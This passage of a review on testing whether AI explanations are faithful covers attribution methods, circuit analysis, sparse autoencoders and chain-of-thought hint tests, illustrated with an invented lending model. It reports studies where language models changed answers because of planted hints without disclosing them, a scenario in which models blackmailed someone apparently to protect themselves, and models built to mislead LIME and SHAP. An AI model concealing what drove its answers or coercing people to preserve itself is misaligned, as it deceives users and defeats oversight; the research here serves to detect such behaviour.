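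For images, researchers often treat the object's outline as the right answer. *ShapBPT* (2026) points out that a model may recognise an object from one part of it or from something that tends to appear nearby, so a faithful map doesn't have to match the outline. The paper therefore adds a test on an ideal model, whose output is the share of the object's pixels that are visible. On 574 images, the paper's own method of dividing an image into regions beat its direct competitor whenever both had the same computing budget. The right answer is certain for this model, but the model is so simple that every pixel of the object counts equally and independently of the others.

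*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) uses interventions to define the correct attribution, so a feature's importance depends on how the model's output responds when the feature is changed. The correct answer therefore depends on the model instead of the rule behind the data. If a method fails on a simple planted rule, auditors have good reason to doubt it on a harder model, as long as the method and the test are meant to measure the same thing. A method that passes may still fail on a real lending model with hundreds of correlated features.

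### Small changes to the input

Stability tests alter an input slightly and measure how much the attribution changes. If two applicants differ by €10 of debt and the model gives them practically the same score, one might expect their explanations to match closely. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses a score called Average Sensitivity. Other papers report the largest change instead of the average. Here too, the result depends on the test's settings, such as the number of altered copies. *VARSHAP* (2025) used 10 per input in each of its stability tests, which may be too few to find the largest change.

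A related test changes the input and the model together so that the output stays exactly the same. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a version by Kindermans and colleagues in which any change in the attribution counts as unwanted. Gradient times Input can fail such a test, as it did in the earlier example when the model switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

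Stability doesn't establish faithfulness, because an explanation that always listed debts first would be stable for every applicant and every model. A faithful attribution may also need to change suddenly. Suppose the lender that adds 10 points for high debts combined with a short time in the job counts less than a year as short. For an applicant who has been in her job for 11 months, the Shapley value assigns 5 of those points to her debts. Two months later the model no longer adds the 10 points, so an attribution that still assigned about 5 points to her debts would be wrong.

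Combining tests helps because a fixed list of reasons passes a stability test but fails the randomisation test, while random noise does the opposite. Neither test protects against deliberate deception, since a provider can build a model that misleads LIME and SHAP by behaving differently on the altered copies they create than on real applications.

### Why the tests rank methods differently

Even tests that sound alike can prefer opposite explanations. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three common measures:

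- Sufficiency is the fall in the output when the tester keeps only the features that the explanation names. A small fall is better.
- Comprehensiveness is the fall when the tester deletes only those features. A large fall is better.
- Infidelity is the average of (φ·*I* − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)])², where *I* is a change to the input and φ is the list of attributions. It compares the change in output that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs, and a low value is better.

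The paper proves that any two of these measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders. An invented loan model shows how this happens for the first two measures. The model adds 20 points if an applicant has high debts, a missed payment or both, and 10 points for a short time in the job. An applicant with all three problems scores 30. One explanation names her debts and another names her short time in the job.

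| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High debts | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Short time in job | 10 | 20 | 20 | 10 |

High debts rank higher on sufficiency because they add 20 points on their own. They rank lower on comprehensiveness because the missed payment still adds the same 20 points after the tester deletes them. The explanation that names high debts is better for an applicant who wants to know what was enough to raise her score. The other explanation is better if she wants to know which single problem to fix, since clearing her debts alone wouldn't change her score.

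Binder and colleagues also found this kind of conflict in experiments comparing the randomisation test with an occlusion test, which replaced patches of an image with blurred copies and checked whether the prediction changed most where the map had marked the image as important. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients in the randomisation test, but clearly better than all three in the occlusion test. Several versions of Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, also beat those three in the occlusion test. Choosing a method by the randomisation test alone would have ruled out Guided Backpropagation, one of the better methods in the occlusion test.

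*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) changed the strength of 116 sparse features inside a language model and compared the effects with attributions calculated for a linear classifier that used those features. The SHAP scores had a rank correlation of 0.256 with the size of the effects, but −0.054 with their direction, which is indistinguishable from no relationship. The classifier's own weights had a much higher correlation with direction, at 0.410. In this experiment, SHAP was therefore somewhat useful for finding features that mattered, but not for predicting which way they would push the output.

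Shanklin and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't expect a single correct measure, because "accurately describes the model" leaves open what the explanation claims, which altered inputs are relevant to that claim and how to combine the results. They examine a procedure that a US bank proposed for choosing the principal reasons it must give refused borrowers. The procedure ranks possible equal-length lists of reasons by their average contribution under a version of SHAP. The setting justifies some of the procedure's choices, since a notice has to be short, but not others.

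This view convincingly explains some inconsistencies, but not all. In the example above, sufficiency and comprehensiveness differ because they measure different things, so better measurement wouldn't remove the conflict. But Picard and colleagues got different rankings from the same deletion test after changing only the replacement pixels, and it is hard to see what purpose would make black the right replacement and grey the wrong one.

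### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients can't reveal

Certain attributions cannot answer some questions about a model, however well they do in tests. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proved this for questions about how a model behaves when one feature changes. One such question is whether a refused applicant's risk score would fall if she paid off some of her debts.

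The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and the average reference output. Linear here means that if the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME.

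The first assumption is that the feature can vary around the applicant's value and that some reference inputs lie outside the range she is asking about. If she wants to know about debts within €1,000 of her own, at least one reference applicant's debt must differ from hers by more than €1,000. The second assumption is that the family of possible models includes models that show any behaviour she wants to distinguish near her value and consist of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet this condition.

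Suppose she uses the attribution to decide between "the score rises with debts near my value" and "the score falls". Bilodeau and colleagues measure her success by the worst case. Specificity is her chance of answering "rises" for the rising model on which she does worst, and sensitivity is her chance of answering "falls" for the falling model on which she does worst. The theorem states that, for any way of turning the attribution into an answer,

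specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

The two chances therefore add up to at most 1. Guessing also reaches 1, whether by tossing a coin (0.5 for each) or by always answering "rises" (1 and 0), so in this sense the attribution is no better than guessing.

An invented model with a single feature shows why. The applicant owes €10,000, and the reference applicant owes €5,000. Two possible models give these risk scores:

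| Debts | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| €5,000 (reference) | 20 | 20 |
| €9,000 | 29 | 31 |
| €10,000 (applicant) | 30 | 30 |
| €11,000 | 31 | 29 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the attribution at 30 − 20 = 10 for both models. But paying off €1,000 would lower her score under Model 1 and raise it under Model 2, so nobody can tell from the attribution which model is scoring her. The proof shows that such pairs exist for any attribution value and any two behaviours, including for models with many features.

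This theorem goes further than the one by Han and colleagues, because the failure is in the neighbourhood that the applicant asked about. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do have the two properties, and the problem is what users infer from their numbers. Summaries sometimes overstate this theorem. Sarpong and Commey, for instance, say it shows that no attribution method can have a small set of reasonable properties at once, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable.

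The theorem concerns the worst model in a large family, and SHAP may be more reliable on real models, so the result doesn't mean that SHAP points the wrong way half the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied more typical cases. They proved that, for one simple family of curves, the sign of the attribution differs from the direction of the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained 10 neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 test cases per dataset, they changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had predicted the direction and importance of the effect.

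SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all of these comparisons. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, probably because those networks were simple and the questions were about small changes. On images, all five methods were close to guessing. The experiment used relatively small networks and tested SHAP on a question that a contribution isn't designed to answer. The test is still a fair one of how people use SHAP, because applicants and companies read a positive number as a reason to reduce the feature.

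The theorem does not rule out reliable attribution in every case. If the model is linear, all of these methods can recover its behaviour. For any model, the gradient reliably shows the effect of very small changes. A lender can also restrict its model in advance, for example by requiring that the score never falls as debts rise, which would rule out Model 2. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead of single ones, but for a different reason. It proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions if the features in a group are correlated.

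The most direct solution is to run the model on the changed input, which is also how a tester checks a counterfactual explanation. Checking every change within a range takes more runs, and Bilodeau and colleagues calculated how many. Suppose the output can't change faster than the feature does, and the tester wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can move the output by more than 1%. After *n* random trials, the chance of detecting such an effect is at least 1 − 0.6*ⁿ*, or about 92% with five trials. The test produces no false alarms. With 10 features changing together, the same task takes roughly 20,000 trials.

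These guarantees require a known limit on how fast the model's output can change as its input changes. A model built from decision trees has no such limit because its output jumps. The guarantees also require access to the model. A lender can run five trials in well under a second, but a refused applicant usually can't run any.

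## How to test explanations from language models and from model internals

An auditor can test a language model's written reasons by changing something and running the model again, even though the reasons contain no numbers to check. This can show whether the text leaves out something that affected the answer, and whether the reasons it gives made any difference.

### The hint test

The hint test is used to find omissions in a model's explanations. To apply it to the lender's model, a tester first runs an application without a hint and records the decision, say an approval. She then adds a line such as "A senior loan officer thinks this applicant should be refused" and runs the model again. If the decision changes to a refusal, she reads the model's reasons. They pass if they mention the officer's opinion and fail if they mention only the applicant's debts. She ignores runs in which the decision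 stayed the same, because they give no evidence that the hint had an effect.

Turpin and colleagues used an early form of this test in 2023. They biased prompts towards one answer, for instance by attributing it to an expert or by arranging the worked examples so that the correct answers followed a positional pattern. The cues changed the models' answers, but the step-by-step explanations didn't mention them. In 2025 Anthropic tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that when a hint had changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. When further training rewarded models for using hints, the rate of acknowledgement stayed below 2%.

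Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are openly available, using 498 multiple-choice questions. For each question, every hint pointed to the same wrong answer. One type of hint only reordered the options and rarely worked, so Young left it out of the main analysis. With the other five types, models switched to the suggested answer in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

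Young also scored the same cases in a second way, which accepted any text containing a relevant keyword, such as "professor said", and sent only the remaining texts to a panel of three language models. Its overall rate was 82.6%, and the two methods often disagreed about which hints the models disclosed:

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
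|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate in one column and the highest in the other. This is probably because Sonnet checked whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the keyword check looked only for a mention of it. A text that mentions the professor's opinion but argues for the answer on other grounds could pass the keyword check and fail Sonnet's.

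Results for the same model also vary between studies. Young measured a disclosure rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that more explicit hints, updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement could explain the difference. A disclosure rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the hints and the scoring method.

The rate also doesn't measure how often answers change when a hint is added. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged hints much more often than Seed-1.6-Flash (68.3% against 39.7%), but its answers also changed about twice as often (in 44.6% of runs against 22.4%). By these figures, both models changed their answer without acknowledging the hint in roughly 14% of hinted runs. Some of those changes may have had nothing to do with what the hint said, since Young ran each question only once without a hint and once with each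 hint. Adding almost any text can change a close decision, and an explanation that doesn't mention the hint would then be correct.

Users often see less of the reasoning than researchers do. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the chain of thought with the final answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the result. The chain of thought mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only 33%. In 55.4% of cases, only the chain of thought mentioned it. A lender that sends applicants only the final text can't use the 88% figure as evidence that its explanations are complete.

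### Whether an omission makes the reasons false

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as false. A readable paragraph can't include everything that happens in a large network, so the hint may be one of the things left out. They gave hints to three small language models and found that at least 80% of the explanations failed the hint test. They then replaced the reasoning in the failed cases with three dots and ran the models again. In many settings, this changed the answer more than 20% of the time, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

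Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 explanations for each question, to see whether more attempts would produce one that mentioned the hint. If *n* of these explanations lead to the hinted answer and *c* of them mention the hint, the chance of finding at least one mention among *k* randomly chosen explanations is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With a professor's opinion as the hint, the chance was close to 90% for the model gemma-3-4b-it when *k* was 16. The other two models stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the question's metadata or consisted of black squares beside an option, extra attempts made little difference for any of the models.

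The 90% is compatible with a low rate of mentioning the hint in each of the 16 attempts, although Zaman and Srivastava take it as a sign that the explanations were mostly incomplete. If 13% of the explanations for every question mentioned the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be about 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89%. An applicant normally receives one explanation, and at that rate it would leave out the hint 87% of the time.

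An explanation's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that its stated reasons are false. A loan applicant's debts may have contributed to the rejection even if the loan officer's opinion was decisive. But an explanation that mentioned only the debts would still mislead her about what she needed to challenge.

Automatic scores can't safely replace the hint test. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) applies a standard faithfulness score to explanations of answers to maths questions. In some cases, a hint had changed the answer but the explanation didn't mention it. A good score should rate those explanations lower than genuine ones. This score did so less often than chance (0.5), at 0.389 for a Llama model and 0.251 for a Qwen model. But the genuine and hinted explanations came from different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain some of this.

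### Editing the input that the reasons cite

An auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites, as when the lender changes the applicant's eight months in her job to eight years. A language model's output is usually partly random, so the auditor should run both versions many times. Suppose the model refuses the original application in 70 of 100 runs and the edited one in 64 of 100. With that many runs, a difference of less than about 13 could easily be due to chance, so this result wouldn't show that her time in the job mattered.

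As with deletion tests, a true reason can appear irrelevant if another fact is enough to cause a refusal on its own, so the auditor should also edit the stated reasons at the same time.

A second version of the test adds a fact instead of changing one. Zaman and Srivastava describe methods that insert words to reverse the model's prediction, then check whether the new explanation reflects those words. For example, the lender's auditor could add that the applicant's contract is temporary. This works like the hint test, but uses the kind of information that real applications contain.

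Testers can also change something that the reasons never mention. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had the language model Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a job candidate. They kept the résumé the same but changed the name to suggest a Black or White woman or man. They note that a model's reasoning virtually never mentions this kind of bias, so they examined how the names influenced the reasoning itself. For each résumé and name, they generated 500 chains of thought, restarted the model after each sentence, and measured how different kinds of sentence changed the chance of an interview. For instance, sentences that described the candidate's earlier job as more senior lowered that chance.

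The candidate's name changed the model's reasoning, which helped explain the bias. A rejected candidate could therefore receive a reason that affected the decision without learning that her name had made the model more likely to raise it.

### Repeating the same decision

An auditor can run the same application through the model 100 times and compare the reasons given in the refusals. Suppose the model refuses the application 60 times, and gives the applicant's time in her job as the main reason in 33 of those runs, her missed payments in 18 and her debts in 9. How to interpret these counts depends on when the model writes its reasons.

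If the model gives its decision first, the computation behind the decision is the same in every run, and chance affects only which words the program picks. At most one of the three accounts of the main reason can then be right. If the model reasons first, that reasoning is part of the computation, and different runs may reach a refusal in different ways. All three accounts could then be true of their own runs, but the reason for the applicant's refusal would depend partly on chance.

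In Zaman and Srivastava's experiment, for example, some explanations for the same hinted answer mentioned the professor and others didn't. Consistent explanations wouldn't establish the model's actual reasons either, because it could give the same false account 100 times.

Resampling can also test how much a single sentence in a chain of thought affects the outcome. Macar and colleagues used an invented scenario in which four models sometimes blackmailed someone, apparently to protect themselves. They took chains of thought that led to blackmail, removed one sentence at a time and had the model continue from that point 100 times. Models often wrote the same idea again later, so the team repeated the removal until the idea no longer reappeared. Sentences about the model's own survival were the easiest to eliminate, and removing them hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Removing sentences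 that set out a plan had a larger effect.

Macar and colleagues conclude that self-preservation doesn't seem to meaningfully drive the blackmail. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that writing the sentences about self-preservation made little difference. A goal could still influence a network's computation when the text doesn't mention it, just as a hint can.

Their method also reveals a problem with editing the reasoning by hand. When the team inserted handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns, the models' decisions changed very little. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. An auditor who inserts her own sentence and sees no change may have learned only that the model ignores text that doesn't fit.

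### Reasoning text as partial evidence

Reasoning can carry the influence of a hint it never mentions. Macar and colleagues showed this with 40 multiple-choice questions on which a hint made a wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each question, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint, gave the model the question and the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often the model chose the hinted answer.

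The increase was usually gradual, which suggests that the hint had slightly biased many steps. For example, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often with a hint, and that word often precedes a change of mind. Someone who read the reasoning could find each step sensible and still miss the cause of the error. But the text was part of how the model reached its answer, not a story invented afterwards.

An auditor can therefore learn more from what the reasoning mentions than from what it leaves out. If the lender's model writes that the applicant's postcode suggests a high risk, she can test this by changing the postcode and running the model again. If the reasoning never mentions the postcode, she has learned very little about whether it mattered. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model even when the reasoning isn't fully faithful. Researchers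 define "monitorability" as how well someone can detect a model's important behaviour by reading its reasoning. Young also cites Meek and colleagues, who found that monitorability varied sharply between model families.

Measurements from inside the network can reveal some of what the text omits. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained probes to predict whether a model would use a hint. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning did as well as another language model that read the whole text, and probes applied after the reasoning did better. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues track how ideas emerge and move through a network's layers as it writes each word, and train a classifier on these traces to detect where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. An auditor can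 use such tools to find explanations to doubt, but she would need to identify the parts of the network that produced the decision before she could offer a better explanation.

### How researchers find and check a circuit

The basic way to find a circuit, transferring activity between two runs of the model, is called activation patching. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, define the effect of a part *S* on an input *x* as

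*s*(*S*, *x*) = *M*(*x*) − *M*(*x* with the activity of *S* replaced),

where *M* is the output of interest. In the loan example, *M* could be the risk estimate, which is 34% for the real application and, let us say, 26% for a copy without the missed payments. If a researcher transfers one part's activity from the copy into the run on the real application and the estimate falls to 31%, that part has an effect of 3 points.

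Researchers can apply the same method to the connections between parts. An automated version works backwards from the output and deletes every connection whose effect is below a chosen threshold. It needs a separate run of the model for each connection. A faster method, edge attribution patching, estimates all the effects from two runs and one gradient calculation. Because it relies on gradients, an important connection can appear to have no effect if the output has levelled off.

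The researcher then has to check the proposed circuit as a whole. One test is necessity, or how much of the behaviour disappears when she disables the circuit. Another is sufficiency, or how much remains when she disables everything else. In the invented example, the missed payments raise the estimate by 8 points, and she might find this:

| Test | Activity she takes from the copy | Risk estimate | Result |
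|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The circuit's | 28% | 6 of the 8 points disappear (75%) |
| Sufficiency | Everything outside the circuit | 31% | 5 of the 8 points remain (63%) |

She should compare both results with those for the same number of randomly chosen parts. Barez and colleagues also recommend testing specificity, which is the circuit's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and related ones. If disabling the supposed missed-payment circuit took 6 points off for missed payments and 6 for court judgments, its specificity would be 0.5, and "bad news" would be a more accurate label.

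According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Networks often have several pathways that can do the same job, so disabling one may have little effect. Their survey also describes newer methods that find a circuit for a single prompt. Such a circuit is more useful to a refused applicant than one averaged over many people's applications, although it too can leave out part of the cause.

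### Many circuits in one small network

Even a circuit with perfect scores may not be the only one with them. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. Its task was XOR, answering "yes" if exactly one of the two inputs is 1.

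The team tested each circuit by running it without the rest of the network, and 85 circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each of these circuits as a series of logical steps that matched the activity of its neurons. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

The interpretations can describe different procedures because XOR has several equivalent definitions. One network could check whether at least one input is 1 and then rule out the case where both are. Another could check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then output "yes" if either is true.

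Méloux and colleagues also searched in the other direction, starting with two possible procedures and looking for groups of neurons that behaved like the intermediate steps. A group counted as a match only if it responded correctly when the researchers swapped activity between inputs. Both procedures matched the network perfectly, with a total of 159 different placements of their steps among the neurons. Model multiplicity can't explain these competing accounts, because they all describe one trained network.

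The 85 circuits are weaker evidence than the 159 placements, each of which passed a test based on interventions. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit can easily match the network on all of them. Running a circuit alone tests only whether it is sufficient, and a test of necessity would probably rule out some of the 85. Two circuits also count separately even if they differ by only one connection.

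### Whether larger networks would narrow the choice

A toy network may allow more explanations than a large model trained on many tasks, because it has too little to do. Méloux and colleagues tested the effects of network size and number of tasks separately. When they increased the hidden layers from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one interpretation. When they trained a network with three neurons per layer to perform several logical tasks at once, the number of explanations fell as they added tasks, up to four, and didn't change significantly between four and six.

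Language models are much larger than these networks and perform far more tasks, so the experiments don't show which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues tried one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network has at least that many. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. That is reasonable, but a network that separates two digits is still closer to one that computes XOR than to a model that reads loan applications.

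Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments either. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Someone who wants to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, which has two formulations that assume different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. An engineer who wants the lender's model to give less weight to missed payments could use any circuit that lets her do so reliably.

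An applicant who wants to know why the lender refused her may not need a unique circuit. If every valid circuit begins with her missed payments and raises the risk estimate, she can rely on that much, whichever neurons are involved. Similarly, in every valid account of the XOR network, the answer depends on both inputs. Claims about the steps in between can be harder to justify. If one interpretation is that the network first classifies her as unreliable and then raises her risk estimate, another is that it adds up separate warnings, and both pass the same tests, the lender has no grounds for telling her that the model classified her as unreliable.

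### Whether retraining finds the same features

Many recent circuits consist of sparse features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder, itself a small network, splits a network's activity into these features. Its training starts from random numbers, so a second training run might find different features.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same part of the language model Llama 3 8B, using the same data but different random seeds. The runs shared only 30% of about 131,000 features. Features also changed between runs in other layers, in two other language models and with other types of autoencoder, though the extent depended on the type. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, rather than a complete list of what the model "truly" uses.

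Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the network's activity and preserve its predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial details of the text.

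Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features often reflect a structure that reappears in every run but is split into different features each time. As a simplified example, suppose a network represents missed payments as (1, 0) and a short time in the job as (0, 1), so an applicant with both problems is (1, 1). One autoencoder might learn those two directions and represent her as one unit of each. Another might learn the diagonals, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), and represent her as 1.41 units of the first. Both would reconstruct the network's activity almost exactly. But a person labelling the features would probably call the first pair "missed payments" and "short time in job", and the first diagonal something like "risky applicant".

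Two lenders using the same model could give the same applicant different reasons because they trained their autoencoders with different random seeds. Common features are stable across seeds, which makes this less likely for ordinary applications. That stability is less reassuring for an applicant with unusual circumstances, because a rare feature that has little effect on average can still matter in her case.

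Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half the features stay the same across seeds. They advise researchers to publish this figure, look for results that hold across several types of autoencoder, and present the features as one valid approximation. They also explain that, even within a single run, a feature for words that start with "s" may fail to respond to "short" because a more specific feature for that word responds instead. An auditor who relied on the general feature would wrongly conclude that the word was absent.

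### Readable copies and readable models

To make circuits easier to read, researchers can build a replacement model, a copy in which sparse features replace part of the computation, and then graph how those features affect one another for one prompt. The graph gives more detail than a circuit made of large components, but it describes the original model only as far as the copy matches it. Barez and colleagues cite a test on a fairly small, 18-layer model in which the full replacement chose the same most likely next word as the original for only about half of the prompts. Researchers can make the copy match exactly on a given prompt only by adding error terms and reusing parts of the original's computation, and the graph does not explain either of these.

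Training the features also takes a lot of computing time. For one model with 9 billion parameters, it took about 3,844 hours on an advanced graphics processor, although researchers can reuse the features for many prompts.

Barez and colleagues consider current testing standards inadequate because researchers often report hand-picked examples and leave out simple comparisons. They propose judging every method on five questions: (1) whether its scores match the effects of interventions, (2) how much of the behaviour it explains, (3) whether its findings hold with a new seed or a reworded input, (4) whether the parts it identifies are necessary, sufficient and specific, and (5) whether people can use the result. A circuit that reproduces the model's answers perfectly could still fail the third question, and so could a feature that disappears after retraining.

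Another approach is to train a model to be readable from the start. Barez and colleagues describe models in which most of the connections are exactly zero. The circuits in these models are much smaller, and disabling parts of the network confirmed that the circuits were both necessary and sufficient. But these models need far more computing power to train, and researchers have struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero connections, a tiny number for a language model.

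Guide Labs has built a larger readable model, Steerling-8B, with 8 billion parameters. Madsen and colleagues trained it to pass its predictions through a layer of concepts that people can understand, chosen from a library of more than 33,000. The score for each possible next word is an exact sum of contributions from these concepts and an unlabeled remainder. By the company's own measurements, its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

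With this design, an auditor can find out how much a concept contributed to a word without searching for a circuit. But the sum can be exact even if a label is wrong, and any influence that passes through the remainder stays unexplained. The auditor would still have to change the missed payments in an application and check whether the concept with that name changes too.

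## What to rely on and report when explanations conflict

A lender with two conflicting explanations of one refusal shouldn't start by asking which is right, because both may be correct answers to different questions. It can work through the conflict in this order:

1. State the question the user needs answered.
2. Drop any method that answers a different question.
3. Rule out sampling error.
4. Test the remaining explanations for faithfulness.
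5. Report whatever is still unsettled.

Sarpong and Commey's four-step diagnosis covers much of the second and third steps, but matching two methods' settings doesn't help if neither method answers the applicant's question.

Suppose a model puts an applicant's risk of default at 34%, compared with an average of 12% for approved applicants, and she asks why hers is higher. Of the lender's four explanations, a gradient ranks her missed payments first, SHAP and a self-explanation rank her short time in the job first, and Integrated Gradients ranks her debts first. The lender drops the gradient because it measures how sensitive the prediction is to small changes in each feature rather than how much each feature contributed. The SHAP values came from only 10 random orders of adding the features, so the lender repeats the calculation with 1,000. It then sets one feature at a time to the average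 for approved applicants and reruns the model.

| Percentage points | Debts | Missed payments | Short time in job |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, 10 orders | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| SHAP, 1,000 orders | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Fall in the estimate when the lender resets this feature | 9 | 6 | 6 |

The larger sample removes the conflict over the main reason. The self-explanation included a factor that did raise her estimate, but it left out her debts, which raised it more. SHAP and Integrated Gradients still rank the other two features differently, and the resets don't settle which counted more. The lender can therefore tell her that her debts raised her estimate most, and that her missed payments and short time in the job also raised it. It can add that it can't say which of those two counted more.

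If the applicant had asked what to change to get a loan, the lender would have dropped all the attributions at the second step and run changed versions of her application through the model.

### One method, an average or enforced agreement

If explanations still conflict after these steps, the simplest option is to rely on one method and write down the reason for choosing it before seeing any results. Few practitioners seem to choose a method this carefully. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 18 said they had picked a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 16 because it was popular. Only 10 cited rigorous research behind it. Eight had either not checked whether the method was faithful or assumed that it was.

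For models built from decision trees, Sarpong and Commey recommend TreeSHAP with a marginal value function as the default. A fixed default makes it harder for a lender to pick whichever explanation suits it, but it also hides the conflict between explanations. Sarpong and Commey also describe an emerging preference in medicine for reporting several methods side by side and analysing where they differ.

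Averaging the scores from several methods often gives a meaningless result. For the earlier formula 2*a* + 3*b* and an applicant at (4, 1), the gradient gives 2 and 3, while Gradient times Input gives 8 and 3. The averages are 5 and 3, and the 5 is neither a slope nor a contribution. If the lender recorded debts in euros instead of thousands of euros, the 5 would become about 4, even though the applicant and the model were the same.

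Averaging makes sense when the numbers measure the same thing. Repeated runs of one sampled method have independent errors, which partly cancel out. A lender can also average Integrated Gradients over many reference applicants to get the applicant's average difference from that group. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the methods share.

A more ambitious option is to change the model. In 2023, Schwarzschild and colleagues proposed penalizing a model during training when its explainers disagree. This could help if it led to a simpler model that is easier to describe correctly. But training for agreement doesn't directly reward accurate explanations, and two explainers can agree because they miss the same thing.

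For example, suppose a model adds 10 points to the risk score of anyone who lives within 5 km of a certain railway station. Slightly changing the distance for an applicant who lives 2 km away doesn't change her score, so the gradient and SmoothGrad with a small amount of noise both give distance an importance of zero. They agree perfectly, although moving her to 6 km would lower her score by 10 points. A lender that rewarded agreement between these two methods would have no reason to reject this model.

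Explanations of the retrained model also can't tell an applicant why the old one refused her.

### A model that people can read

A model designed to be readable doesn't need a separate method to estimate how it works. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer such models where feasible, but note that no readable design is known for many modern models, including large language models.

Guide Labs disputes the assumption that making models readable must involve greater trade-offs as they grow. Madsen and colleagues report that the concept layer in their models caused a small, fixed loss over a thousandfold range of computing power. In Steerling-8B, this layer makes up 4% of the parameters, and they calculate that the share would fall below 1% in the largest models. These are the company's own measurements.

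The two groups also set different standards for interpretability. Moshkovitz and colleagues call a model interpretable only if it is simple enough for people to follow, which would probably exclude a model with more than 33,000 concepts.

Attribution methods can disagree even about a readable model, as they did about 2*a* + 3*b*, but an applicant who has the formula can work out the answer to whichever question she meant. A lender with a few dozen features can realistically use a readable model, and should have to show that a more complex one predicts much better before using it instead.

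### Showing people the conflict

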